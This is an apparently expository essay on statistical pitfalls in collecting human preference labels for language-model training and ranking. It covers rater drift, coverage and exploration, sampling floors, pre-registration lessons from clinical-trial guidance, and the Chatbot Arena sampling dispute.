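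If the old checkpoint is no longer available, a third model that appeared in both rounds can link them. Suppose this model's win rate rose from 50% to 55% between March and June. Subtracting that rise from the new checkpoint's apparent five-point gain leaves a gain of zero. *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls* studies a regression that extends this idea to many arms by estimating a separate time effect for each period. The method controls the Type I error rate when time affects all arms equally on the regression's scale, but can fail to do so otherwise. The adjustment also adds noise. If each of the four win rates is based on 500 labels, the standard error of the adjusted gain is 4.5 points.

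### What is known about drift in preference labels

Evidence on drift in preference labels is limited. The largest study covers a public voting site, and most of the others are small or involve different kinds of labels.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes cast on Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024. Visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and choose one, call a tie or say that both are bad. The analysis included only pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an overall average of 17.1%.

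Several checks suggest that voters had become harder to please. The share rose by 1.90 points a month among votes from the same network address, the closest available proxy for a single person. New voters were also harsher on their first recorded vote than earlier voters had been on theirs, so replacing raters can shift the results too. The rise persisted on easy English prompts and after adjusting for prompt type and changes to the website. The data contained no prompt text, so subtler changes in what people asked could also have contributed.

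Choices between the two answers were much steadier. Among 2024 votes that chose one answer, the stronger model's share showed no trend over more than seven months (95% interval for the change: −1.9 to 1.9 points). This favours pairwise choices over ratings of whether an answer is acceptable, because pooling such ratings from different periods mixes different standards. But pairwise choices can also shift. The stronger model's share fell during the first months of the data, when votes were few, and a flat average can hide opposite changes in different pairs.

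Smaller studies have asked people to judge the same material twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called it much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Random variation in people's choices could produce this result without any drift in their preferences. Ignoring ties, someone who always has an 80% chance of choosing one particular response over the other would repeat their earlier choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

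*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports larger swings in PRISM, where people rated answers on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Among 683 pairs of nearly identical items rated by the same person, about 20% differed by at least 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues note that more widely used preference datasets lack the repeated items or timing data needed to check for such swings. By contrast, in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), every repeated rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale, but those raters were judging how similar two responses were.

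Evidence on fatigue comes mostly from other tasks. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports on three students who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 Setswana tweets. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, and two of them increasingly gave the same label many times in a row. Agreement was also much lower when the students labelled the same tweet more than a day apart, so fatigue is hard to separate from scheduling. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes one person who labelled images almost perfectly for about 120 trials and then deteriorated sharply. The researchers chose that person as an example of drift, so the case does not show how common the pattern is.

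A rater's labelling can also change abruptly between rounds. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), one of two annotators labelled 5.6% of recent papers' sentences as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. The annotator labelled the batches on different days, and neither batch showed a trend within it. Because the items appeared in random order, such a shift affects comparisons between groups of papers less than it affects the overall rate.

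Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' preferences in the same direction, so that averaging over raters would not remove the shift. They propose an audit but have not measured this shift. None of these studies isolates the effect of revised instructions on preference labels. A developer could measure that effect by randomly assigning raters to the old or new instructions for part of a round.

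Prompts and the allocation of comparisons among models can change at the same time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena's mix of languages varied over time, while mathematics, coding and longer conversations became more common. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports that the site samples new models heavily after launch, often against their predecessors. Pooled win rates can mislead under these conditions. But launch timing made no difference to the 2026 paper's results, which concern how similar models affect each other's odds.

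### Anchor comparisons and a reference arm

Anchor comparisons are stored prompts, each with a fixed pair of responses, that raters judge in every round. Since the material never changes, a shift in the results beyond chance must come from the raters, the instructions or how the website presents the task. Having both continuing and new raters judge the anchors helps separate changes in how individuals judge from changes in who is rating. Continuing raters may remember their earlier answers, so the anchors should be mixed in with ordinary comparisons and spread well apart.

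*Who Drifted* (2026) applies the same idea to AI judges. The current judge regularly rescores a fixed set of items that humans labeled before monitoring began. If its scores on those items change, the judge has changed, regardless of any change in the system under evaluation.

Anchors cannot reveal a change in the prompts that users send. To detect one, the developer needs a reference arm, which is an unchanged model that answers a random sample of each round's new prompts alongside the candidates. Using the same opponent in every round is not enough. In the opening example, A and B always faced the same reference model, yet their win rates rose by 20 points. Comparing a third, unchanged model with that opponent in each round would have revealed the rise.

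| Check | What stays fixed | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor comparisons | The prompts and both responses | Changes in raters, instructions or presentation | Changes in prompts, or in tastes that the anchors do not test |
| Randomised reference arm | The reference arm's model and its opponent | The combined effect of changes in raters and prompts | The cause of the shift, and drift that affects only some models |

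Chen and colleagues tested whether they could use unchanged models to correct for drift. Of 18 frequently judged models, 17 had a significant rise in "both are bad" votes. For each model, they estimated the monthly shift from pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that shift from the model's own results. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month, but four models still had a significant upward or downward trend. The test used judgements of acceptability, so it does not show how well the method would correct pairwise win rates.

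Anchors should include comparisons with win rates near 50%, because these rates move most when preferences shift. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a shift of 0.4 in the score difference raises a 50% win rate to 60%, but a 95% win rate only to about 97%. Anchors should also cover traits on which raters' preferences might change, such as length, caution and tone, because opposite shifts can cancel in the average.

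Even a good set of anchors will miss small changes. With 200 anchor labels in each of two rounds, the change in a win rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of up to about 10 points. With 2,000 labels per round, the margin is about 3 points. A four-point drift, enough to mislead the developer with 40,000 labels, could easily go unnoticed with the smaller set. Developers should therefore compare arms within rounds even when the anchor win rate appears stable.

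## Keeping data on neglected options

A developer can compare arms within a round only if each arm receives enough labels in that round. Allocation rules make this harder because they shift labels to the arms that seem most useful and away from the rest. A large dataset can therefore contain almost no labels for the arms that matter for a later decision.

Data coverage is how well the collected data represent the prompts, responses and people that matter. It differs from sample size, which is the number of labels. A developer with 100,000 labels, only 50 of them on medical questions, has a large sample but poor data coverage for a medical product. Data coverage also differs from interval coverage, which is how often a confidence interval contains the true value. A 95% confidence interval for the win rate, computed from those 50 labels, might have the correct interval coverage and still be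 28 percentage points wide.

### How bad luck becomes permanent

Suppose thousands of labels show that model A wins 50% of its comparisons with a baseline. A new model, B, has a true win rate of 60%. The developer compares B with the baseline ten times, then gives every further label to whichever model has the higher average. About 17% of the time, B wins four or fewer of its first ten comparisons. All later labels then go to A, so the developer learns nothing more about B, even after collecting another 10,000 labels.

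A small reserve can prevent this. If B receives 5% of the next 1,000 labels, it gets about 50 more comparisons. Even with only four wins in its first ten, its expected average rises to 57%, which puts it back in front.

### Safety and subgroup data in trials

In the draft E20 guideline published by FDA, ICH warns that favouring the most effective treatment can leave too little data on one that is less effective but has a better balance of benefit and risk. Suppose drug A helps 60% of patients and drug B helps 55%, but A occasionally damages the liver. A 700-patient trial that shifts towards A might end with 600 on A and 100 on B. If none of the 100 has liver damage, the true rate on B could still be as high as 3%. With 350 patients on B and no cases, the upper limit would be 0.9%. The skewed trial gives doctors little evidence about B's safety, the main reason to choose it.

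Stopping early has a similar drawback. A trial that ends as soon as a drug's main benefit is clear has fewer patients and often shorter follow-up, so it provides less information on safety, secondary outcomes and subgroups. According to ICH, the need for this information usually limits how early an interim analysis should take place. The limit matters especially for preventive vaccines and for long-term treatments of conditions that do not threaten life. Trials that adapt their sample size need a minimum size for the same reason.

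Narrowing the trial to the patients who seem most likely to benefit leaves another gap in the data. If the drug would have worked for everyone, the trial will have no data to show it, and regulators may approve the drug only for the group investigators studied.

### Rare prompts, safety categories and minority raters

A developer who judges progress by an average win rate could make the same mistake with rare prompts. Suppose 1% of test prompts concern self-harm. If the policy's win rate on those prompts falls from 60% to 20%, the overall rate falls by only 0.4 points. The tenfold reduction in labels that Asghari and colleagues reported is also based on a win rate averaged over 1,000 varied prompts, so it could hide a loss in a small category. However, their method went through the training prompts in random order and chose only which responses to compare, so it didn't neglect any prompts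 during collection.

Reward models perform unevenly. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) evaluates 27 of them on bias, safety, morality and ethical reasoning, using comparisons built from existing test sets. Scores on standard benchmarks were an inadequate guide to performance in these areas, so developers have to measure that performance separately. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that reward models matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and could reward harmful stereotypes. Prompting the models to take a group's perspective was not enough to fix this.

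Neither result shows that too few labels were the cause. In *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), a study of content moderation, the group whose judgements the models matched worst was the largest in the annotator pool, with 169 people. Recruiting more people from a neglected group may therefore not be enough.

A reward model may blend a group's preferences with everyone else's. Suppose most raters prefer answer A to answer B 60% of the time, while one group prefers A only 20% of the time. If that group supplies 10% of the labels, a model that gives each answer a single score predicts that everyone prefers A 56% of the time. The model favours A until the group supplies a quarter of the labels.

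Zhao and Jun's simulation gives the most direct evidence that selection rules can harm data coverage. In it, the near-tie rule neglected all but one kind of hard pair. None of these studies shows an adaptive rule collecting too little data on a safety category or from a group of raters, so that part of the parallel is still an argument by analogy.

### The coverage coefficient

Researchers often measure data coverage for responses with a ratio. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use the coverage coefficient

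$$C = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)},$$

where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy of interest writes response y to prompt x, and μ(y | x) is the same probability for the policy that wrote the labelled responses. If the new policy writes a response 20% of the time and the old one wrote it 0.1% of the time, C is at least 200.

The coefficient C limits how much a reward model's errors can grow when the policy changes. If the average squared error is 0.01 on the labelled responses, it can be at most 0.01 × C on the new policy's responses. When C is 200, that limit is 2, or a typical error of about 1.4 in the score. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an error of that size makes a 50–50 preference between two responses look like 80–20.

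Song and colleagues compare two ways of training on a fixed set of labels. Direct preference optimisation uses only the labelled responses. Reinforcement learning fits a reward model to the same labels, then uses it to score fresh responses from the current policy. They call this method online, although raters never see the fresh responses. They prove that direct preference optimisation needs the coefficient to be bounded for every possible policy, whereas reinforcement learning needs this only for policies within a limited Kullback–Leibler distance of the reference policy.

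Suppose, for example, that a prompt has three possible responses. The reference policy produces each of the first two half the time and never produces the third, so the labels compare only the first two. Direct preference optimisation depends on how the ratio of their probabilities has changed, so it cannot distinguish the reference policy from one that produces each of them 1% of the time and the third 98% of the time. Reinforcement learning can, because it would sample the third response constantly, and the penalty for producing a response that the reference never produces is infinite.

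This protection does not require more labels. Song and colleagues modified direct preference optimisation by adding a penalty computed on fresh, unlabelled responses. On a summarisation task, the new method won more comparisons judged by GPT-4 than the original did and stayed closer to the reference policy.

### Why sampling from the current policy can miss good responses

Staying close to the labelled data prevents some mistakes, but it also makes new kinds of response harder to find. Fresh labels on the current policy's responses help only if the policy sometimes produces the good ones. Suppose the policy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the best response to a prompt each time it is sampled. If it generates a thousand pairs of responses to that prompt, there is an 82% chance that the best one is not among the 2,000.

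Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that this can make learning extremely slow. Their example has two possible responses, and the reference policy almost never writes the better one. The developer repeatedly samples a pair from the current policy, obtains a label and updates by direct preference optimisation. With at least some fixed probability, every policy stays well short of the best achievable result for as many as

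$$\tfrac{1}{2}e^{1/(8\tau)}$$

comparisons, where τ is the strength of the Kullback–Leibler penalty. At τ = 0.02 this is about 259 comparisons, and at τ = 0.01 it is about 134,000. A weaker penalty lets the ideal policy rely on responses that the reference almost never writes, and those are the hardest to find by chance.

Unlike the two responses in this example, real responses share features, so a policy can sometimes learn from mediocre answers how to write a better one.

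Exploratory Preference Optimization, or XPO, changes the procedure to encourage unfamiliar responses:

1. The developer samples one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, and a rater compares them.
2. The developer adds the label to all the earlier ones.
3. The developer trains the next policy to minimise

$$\text{loss from direct preference optimisation} + \alpha \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde y_i),$$

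where $\tilde y_i$ is the reference policy's response in comparison i and α controls the amount of exploration. The added term falls when the policy gives less probability to the reference's usual responses, and that probability has to move to others. The ordinary loss limits this wherever raters have already made a choice. If an unfamiliar response turns out to be bad, the next labels lower its probability again.

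The number of labels XPO needs depends on coverability, the smallest coverage coefficient that any single source of responses could achieve for all the policies under consideration. In the two-response example, a source that produces each response half the time has a coefficient of at most 2, no matter how rarely the reference policy produces the better one.

The experimental evidence for XPO is weak. Xie and colleagues ran three rounds with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, using an AI preference model instead of human raters. After the final round, XPO scored 29.4 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 27.3 for the same procedure without the added term. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, the scores were 27.2 and 24.9. They caution that changing the random seed can shift such scores by three or four points.

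An exploration bonus can also fail to increase exploration. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, analysed a common type of bonus used by two methods similar to XPO. With the usual Kullback–Leibler penalty, this bonus leads to the same policies as training without one. With several other penalties, it pushes the policy towards responses that the reference policy already writes often. Li and colleagues proposed a corrected bonus and checked which responses the policy sampled. Developers who use any bonus should run the same check, because a better benchmark score does not show that the policy explored more.

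### When large rounds are enough

Later work shows that deliberate exploration is not always necessary. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated rounds of direct preference optimisation in which all responses come from the current policy. If the rounds are large enough, each update moves the policy closer to the target, so the next round's responses are more informative. Ignoring constants, getting within a distance ε of the target takes about C × ln(1/ε) labels, where C measures how poorly policies far from the target cover it. Sampling only from the starting policy can take about C/ε² labels. At ε = 0.1, that is 100C labels, compared with 2.3C when sampling from the current policy.

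This result is consistent with the proof by Xie and colleagues because it requires large rounds. A round of 64 pairs has about a 1% chance of including a response whose probability is 1 in 10,000, while a round of 10,000 pairs has an 86% chance. The minimum round size grows with C, which can be very large when the starting policy is far from the target. Kim and colleagues also propose adding response pairs chosen in advance by optimal design. In their theory, which assumes linear features and Bradley–Terry preferences, this removes the dependence on C and takes only two rounds.

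Choosing a varied dataset beforehand moves the exploration problem to the collection stage, where somebody still has to find the variety, as Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) point out in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their method repeatedly samples a reward function from a distribution centred on the current estimate, with more spread where labels are scarce, and trains a policy on it. The policy then tries behaviour that might be good, without the heavy computation that many exploration bonuses need.

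*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the analysis to preferences that no set of scores can represent. Relying on the policy's own updates for exploration can again require exponentially many labels. The paper proposes sampling opponents that expose poorly covered types of response. A practical version of this method outperformed standard methods on an 8B-parameter Llama model with the same compute.

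### Setting a sampling floor

When the developer can list the arms in advance, a sampling floor is a simpler safeguard. It guarantees every arm a minimum probability:

$$\pi_k = f + (1-Kf)\,q_k,$$

where K is the number of arms, f is the floor and $q_k$ is the probability that the preferred allocation rule would give arm k. The floor cannot exceed 1/K, at which point every arm has the same probability.

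Sargent and colleagues simulated a ranking of ten models, which form 45 pairs. They spread 10% of 10,000 comparisons uniformly over all pairs and gave the rest to the ten pairs among the five leading models. This gives each pair a floor of 0.1/45, or about 0.22%, of the comparisons. If the same five models lead throughout, a neglected pair receives about 22 comparisons, so a win rate near 50% has a 95% interval of about ±21 percentage points.

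| Share spread uniformly | Comparisons per neglected pair | Comparisons per favoured pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1,000 (±3.1 points) |
| 10% | 22 (±21 points) | 922 (±3.2 points) |
| 43% | 96 (±10 points) | 666 (±3.8 points) |
| 100% | 222 (±6.6 points) | 222 (±6.6 points) |

The 10% floor barely reduces precision for the favoured pairs, but it provides little information about any single neglected pair. Twenty-two comparisons are enough to show that a pair assumed to be evenly matched is really split 80–20, but too few to distinguish a 45% win rate from 55%. The data are more useful when the developer pools them by model. Each of the five weaker models takes part in nine neglected pairs, so it receives about 200 comparisons, and its average win rate has a margin of about 7 points.

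For safety categories, the developer should base the floor on the number of labels needed to detect a failure. If a policy gives a dangerous answer to 1% of the prompts in a category, the developer needs about 300 responses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer. In a round with 10,000 labels and one new response per label, the floor for that category would be 3%. Detecting a failure rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 responses, so a dedicated safety test would probably be more practical.

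A floor guarantees data only on the arms the developer has listed, such as a prompt category or a finished model. It cannot make a policy write a response that it would otherwise never write. Getting such responses still requires exploration or another source.

### What happens when the floor shrinks to zero

A developer might start with a high floor and lower it as the results become clearer. Sargent and colleagues prove that if the floor falls to zero, estimates of win rates can improve more slowly. With a fixed floor, the error in a pair's estimated win rate shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the total number of comparisons, so four times as many comparisons halve the error. Their theorem covers a pair whose true win rate is the same for every prompt and is neither 0 nor 1. If the probability of sampling that pair approaches zero, no regular estimator of its win rate can keep the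 1/√T rate, even if it also uses an AI judge's ratings.

An estimator is regular if its error, measured in units of 1/√T, behaves the same way when the true win rate shifts by an amount of that size. This condition excludes estimators that are accurate only by luck. For example, an estimator that always reports 50% is exactly right if the true rate is 50%, but it still reports 50% when the true rate is slightly different.

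The theorem does not rule out learning the win rate more slowly. If the chance of choosing the pair at comparison t is 1/√t, the pair receives about 200 of the first 10,000 comparisons and about 2,000 of the first million. The estimate still approaches the truth, but 100 times as many total comparisons cut the error by a factor of only about 3, instead of 10. If the chance falls as 1/t², the pair receives fewer than two comparisons on average, however long collection continues.

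An exception would be an AI judge that reproduced every human choice, because the developer would then not need human labels. No judge can do this in practice, since people often choose differently when they see the same pair again.

The developer may also be able to infer how often A beats B from other pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model held exactly, comparing A with C and B with C would be enough. This works poorly when that model is wrong, and the developer cannot check the inference without direct comparisons between A and B.

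### Do floors waste labels?

When the only goal is to find the best model, sampling all options equally wastes labels on poor ones. Sargent and colleagues tested a rule that sent 90% of comparisons to pairs involving a model that might still be the best, and spread the other 10% uniformly. With 10,000 comparisons, this rule correctly certified the best model in 52% of simulated trials, compared with 38% for fully uniform sampling. These results support unequal sampling, but they don't show that a developer should remove the floor, because the better rule kept one.

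The cost of a floor also depends on how expensive each comparison is. In a second simulation, Sargent and colleagues ranked four models whose prices ranged from $0.07 to $40 per million tokens, so floor comparisons involving the most expensive model made up most of the cost. They supplemented the human labels with an AI judge's predictions and lowered the floor as far as the judge's accuracy allowed. A judge that gave the true win probability for every prompt cut costs by 53% with about the same precision. A moderately good judge cut them by 14%, and an uninformative judge barely reduced them. A developer therefore needs to know how accurate the judge is on the neglected arms before lowering their floor.

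The objection is strongest for a finished candidate model that has clearly lost. Its responses will not improve, and if the developer needs no further information about it, they can reasonably drop it from later rounds under a rule set in advance. The objection is weaker for prompt categories. A policy that handles medical questions well after round two may handle them badly after round three, because training on other prompts can change its medical answers too. If the developer has stopped collecting medical labels, the decline will not appear in the preference data.

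## Fixing the rules before the data arrive

When a developer changes course without a rule set in advance, nobody can work out how often such changes would lead to wrong conclusions, because nobody knows what the developer would have done if the results had been different.

Decisions that seem unrelated to the results can cause the same problem. Suppose a new model wins 48% of its comparisons with the old one on general prompts and 58% on coding prompts. If coding makes up 20% of the test, the new model's overall win rate is 50%. If the developer sees these figures and then decides that coding should make up half of the test, the win rate rises to 53%. Either mix could be reasonable, and every label is genuine, but the developer chose the second mix knowing that it would help the new model.

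### Private plans, public plans and improvisation

Pre-specification means setting the rules before anyone sees results that could influence them. The rules can stay private, but pre-registration adds a dated public record of the plan so that outsiders can check the finished work against it. Improvisation means deciding what to do based on the data, with no earlier rule to follow.

A fully pre-specified design can still adapt. Suppose a developer gives each of two candidates 500 comparisons with a baseline and plans to drop one if its win rate trails the other's by more than six percentage points. The developer can't know beforehand whether that will happen, but can calculate how often it would under any assumed win rates. If both candidates truly win half the time, the rule drops one of them in about 6% of collections. If their true win rates are 55% and 50%, it drops the weaker one 38%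 of the time and the stronger one about once in 4,000 collections.

Even a rule that changes the allocation continually can meet this standard. The ranking method of Sargent and colleagues includes a procedure that uses incoming data to determine how much random sampling it needs, and the developer can fix that procedure before the first label arrives. But the method's statistical guarantee applies to a ranking computed at a time chosen in advance, not to one published on whichever day it looks best.

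ICH expects the rules to be set before the trial begins. *The Adaptive designs CONSORT Extension (ACE) statement* (Dimairo, Pallmann and colleagues, 2020), a reporting standard for adaptive trials, also accepts rules written later if nobody has seen the accumulating data by treatment group and the investigators document the date. By that standard, a developer could still write and date the rule for round two while round one is under way, as long as nobody has looked at the win rates.

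Registration arguably suits preference collection better than it suits many other machine-learning experiments, because the human labels for the next round do not exist until raters produce them. A plan dated before the round therefore cannot have drawn on its results. By contrast, a developer can run a public benchmark in private, see the score and then register a plan to run it, so the date on the plan would prove very little.

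### What ICH wants settled in advance

In the draft guideline published by FDA, ICH asks investigators to specify and justify several things before a confirmatory trial starts:

- the number and timing of the interim analyses;
- the type of adaptation and the rule they expect to follow;
- the statistical methods for the interim results and for the final analysis;
- every candidate target, meaning each treatment effect, in each group of patients, that the trial might end up estimating;
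- the safeguards that will stop interim results from influencing how people run the trial.

The requirement about targets would have prevented the problem with the coding prompts. A developer who might report either an overall or a coding win rate would have to define both beforehand, including the mix of prompts used to calculate each.

**Overriding the rule.** ICH accepts that investigators may sometimes need to depart from their rule. In a trial that chooses between two doses, for example, the interim data might show that both work about equally well but the higher one has an unexpected safety problem. The investigators should then be free to choose the lower one. ICH therefore generally recommends analysis methods that remain valid after a departure, and a plan that describes what might lead to one.

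One such method combines the rounds using weights fixed in advance. Suppose a developer compares two models directly and plans two rounds of 500 labels, but after the first round decides to collect 2,000 in the second. Simply pooling the labels would be risky. The developer could keep the second round small after a lucky first round and enlarge it after an unlucky one to dilute the bad luck. With fixed weights, the developer instead calculates a separate result for each round,

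$$z = \frac{\text{win rate} - 50\%}{\text{standard error of the win rate}},$$

and then combines them as

$$z_{\text{combined}} = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

If the models are equally good, $z_2$ has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, however many labels the second round contains and whatever the developer's reason for choosing that number. The combined result therefore has the same distribution, and an ordinary test at the 5% level still has a 5% error rate. If one model wins 53% of the first 500 comparisons and 52% of the next 2,000, the two results are 1.34 and 1.79, and the combined result is 2.21, which exceeds the usual threshold of 1.96. However, the first 500 labels count as much as the next 2,000, so the developer wastes some of the information in the larger round.

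Dimairo and colleagues call a rule binding if the calculated error rate is correct only when investigators obey the rule. Some designs, for example, make it easier to declare success at the end, on the assumption that every trial with poor interim results will have stopped. If investigators let such a trial continue, it could still produce a false positive, and the calculated error rate doesn't include that chance. ICH prefers non-binding rules for stopping a trial that seems likely to fail, because that decision often depends on safety and other information that no formula includes.

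**Simulating the design.** When a design is too complicated to analyse with formulas, ICH asks investigators to simulate it and record how often it reaches a wrong conclusion, how many participants it uses and how accurate its estimates are. They should also compare it with a simpler, well-understood design. ICH suggests that estimating the Type I error rate may take 100,000 or more runs. With 100,000 runs, an estimate near 5% has a margin of error of 0.14 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for 1,000 runs.

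Running a simulation more times does not correct an unrealistic assumption. ICH notes that even for simple designs, nobody can simulate every set of conditions under which a treatment has no effect. If a developer's simulation treats labels as independent, it will produce a reassuring error rate that may not hold when ten raters supply all the labels or when the raters change between rounds. The simulation should therefore include both cases.

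Two European industry groups have complained that the draft ICH E20 guideline calls for more justification of an adaptive design than of a fixed one (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*). One of them, the European Federation of Pharmaceutical Industries and Associations, argued that companies use adaptive designs to deal with uncertainty, not to cut corners. A third group, which represents contract research organisations, suggested scaling the comparison with other designs to the size of the adaptation. That seems sensible for preference collection too. A developer choosing prompts for the next training round hardly needs 100,000 simulations, but one who plans to publish a ranking can run them with little effort.

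### Who sees the interim results

A good plan can still fail if the people running the trial know how it is going. Doctors who hear that a new drug looks disappointing may enrol fewer patients or different ones, and patients may stop taking it or leave the trial. These changes can happen even if the early result was due to chance, and ICH warns that no later analysis can adjust for them.

Confirmatory trials therefore give the interim results to an independent data monitoring committee. A separate group of statisticians prepares the figures, and the committee recommends what to do. The company running the trial can usually carry out the recommendation without seeing the results behind it. ICH does not consider it enough to label the treatments A and B in the summary figures. Staff should not see results by group, and if the company does need some access, it should record who saw what.

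The adaptation can reveal the interim results. If investigators calculate a new sample size from the interim effect, anyone who knows the formula and the new size can work out the effect. ICH suggests allowing only a few possible sizes, so that many results lead to the same size. It also lets investigators move the details of the rule from the protocol to a confidential document.

Confidentiality can therefore conflict with full pre-registration. A developer could get most of the benefits of both by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the plan, which is a short code computed from its text. When the developer later releases the plan, anyone can check that the text matches the code. But a developer could file fingerprints of several plans and release only the plan that makes its results look best, so the public record has to show how many fingerprints it filed.

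In preference collection, the closest equivalent to the unblinded doctor is a rater who has heard which model is winning. Such a rater might favour that model in close comparisons or submit prompts that suit it. Hiding the models' names helps, although a rater may recognise a model's style. The developer can also withhold the running totals from raters, but this is harder on a public leaderboard that displays the standings while people vote.

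Staff who both choose the data and judge the model are probably the greater risk. An engineer whose model trails after round one has a motive to decide that the next round needs more of the prompts it handles well, and may sincerely believe it. Separating the two roles takes little effort when the developer is comparing finished models. A program can apply the allocation rule without showing anyone the win rates, and a colleague who worked on neither model can handle the exceptions.

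During training, the developer has to use each round's labels to improve the policy, so the team cannot avoid seeing them. ICH allows something similar in exploratory trials, such as early dose studies, where the company's own specialists may need to help interpret the interim data. The team can still leave the final measurement to people who did not choose the training data. Applying these lessons to human feedback relies on analogy, because the evidence about changed behaviour concerns doctors and patients.

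### How well trials report what they changed

A plan helps outsiders only if the final report shows whether the investigators followed it. CONSORT, the Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials, is a widely used checklist for reports of randomised trials. Dimairo and colleagues extended it to adaptive designs after surveying specialists from 21 countries. Under the extension, investigators should describe the planned adaptations and the decisions they made. They should also list any important unplanned change, give the reason, and state whether they had seen interim results by treatment group before making it.

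Wang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive designs were primarily used but inadequately reported*, checked 108 drug trials against the extension. Seven of its items are new requirements specific to adaptive trials:

| Information in the trial report | Share of trials |
|---|---|
| Type of adaptive design | 94% |
| Statistical methods suited to the design | 71% |
| Adaptation decisions actually made | 62% |
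| Interim results behind those decisions | 36% |
| Whether participants were similar from stage to stage | 23% |
| Measures to keep interim results confidential | 13% |
| Where to find the full analysis plan | 7% |

Nearly all the reports named the design, but more than a third did not state which adaptations the investigators made. Trials in the highest-ranked journals stated them less often than the others did (54% against 78%). An omission from the report doesn't prove that the investigators skipped the step, and some of the trials without a confidentiality statement may have had a good committee.

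Wang and colleagues searched only up to January 2020, before the extension appeared, so their figures cannot show whether it helped. They found that 87% of trials met the item on unplanned changes. But trials with no such changes also met the item, and a reader of the report cannot detect a change that the investigators never mentioned.

Later evidence is limited. *Adaptive clinical trials in surgery* reviewed six trials, two of which cited the extension. Most of the six gave access to the protocol and the full analysis plan, but at least half did not fully report changes made after the trial started.

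A developer who releases preference data could adapt the checklist with little extra work. For each round, they would report the allocation rule, the sampling probabilities, the mix of raters and prompts, and the decision that followed. They would also list every departure from the plan and whether anyone had seen the win rates beforehand.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by visitors' votes, shows what can happen when people disagree about what the rules were. In 2024, its organisers published a method for choosing which pairs of models to show. The method favours pairs with few votes or highly variable results, to reduce uncertainty in the ranking quickly.

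Researchers from Cohere, Princeton, Stanford and other institutions argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site did not appear to follow this method. They examined data on 243 models from 42 providers. On some days, the sampling rate for models from OpenAI or Google reached 34%, about ten times the highest rate for a provider such as the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers also found that the organisers had removed 205 models without announcing it, while officially listing only 47 as retired.

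Their most serious charge was that a few companies could privately test many unreleased versions of a model at once, keep the best score and withdraw the rest. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they began investigating after one of their models seemed to appear too rarely.

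LMArena rejected most of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any provider could submit as many versions as the site had room for. It said large companies tested more because they built more models. LMArena also confirmed that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience, and noted that its policy explains how it samples.

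The two sides were therefore partly judging the site against different documents. The 2024 method is designed to produce a precise ranking, while showing the best models more often is meant to please visitors. But the researchers also cite a December 2024 post in which the organisers committed to a consistent sampling rate across models. Favouring the best models is hard to reconcile with that commitment, unless the organisers meant consistency among models of similar rank.

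Some of the disagreement is about which models count as open. LMArena objected that open models made up 40.9% of the data, not 8.8%. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives 8.9% for fully open-source models alone, and another 29.7% for models whose developers release the weights but not everything else. Together these make 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

Estimates differ on how much private testing inflates a score. The researchers simulated a company that picks the best of 20 versions and found a gain of about 100 points. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on that simulation, objects that the researchers chose the width of the bell curve from which scores are drawn, and that this width determines the result. LMArena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

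A rough calculation supports the lower figure. On the site's scale, a 400-point gap means the higher-scoring model has ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. A score from 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest-scoring of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high by chance. Chance alone would add 100 points to the top score among 20 identical models only if each model had about 40 votes.

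The versions may also differ in quality, and then choosing the best one brings a real improvement. LMArena makes this argument and considers it good if testing helps companies find the models people prefer.

Even a small inflation can matter when the ranking is close. If 27 identical versions each received 3,000 votes, the highest-scoring one would score about 13 points too high, equivalent to 1.8 percentage points in its win rate. According to Sargent and colleagues, the votes on mathematics prompts in October 2026 were consistent with the top model's true rank being anywhere from first to 29th.

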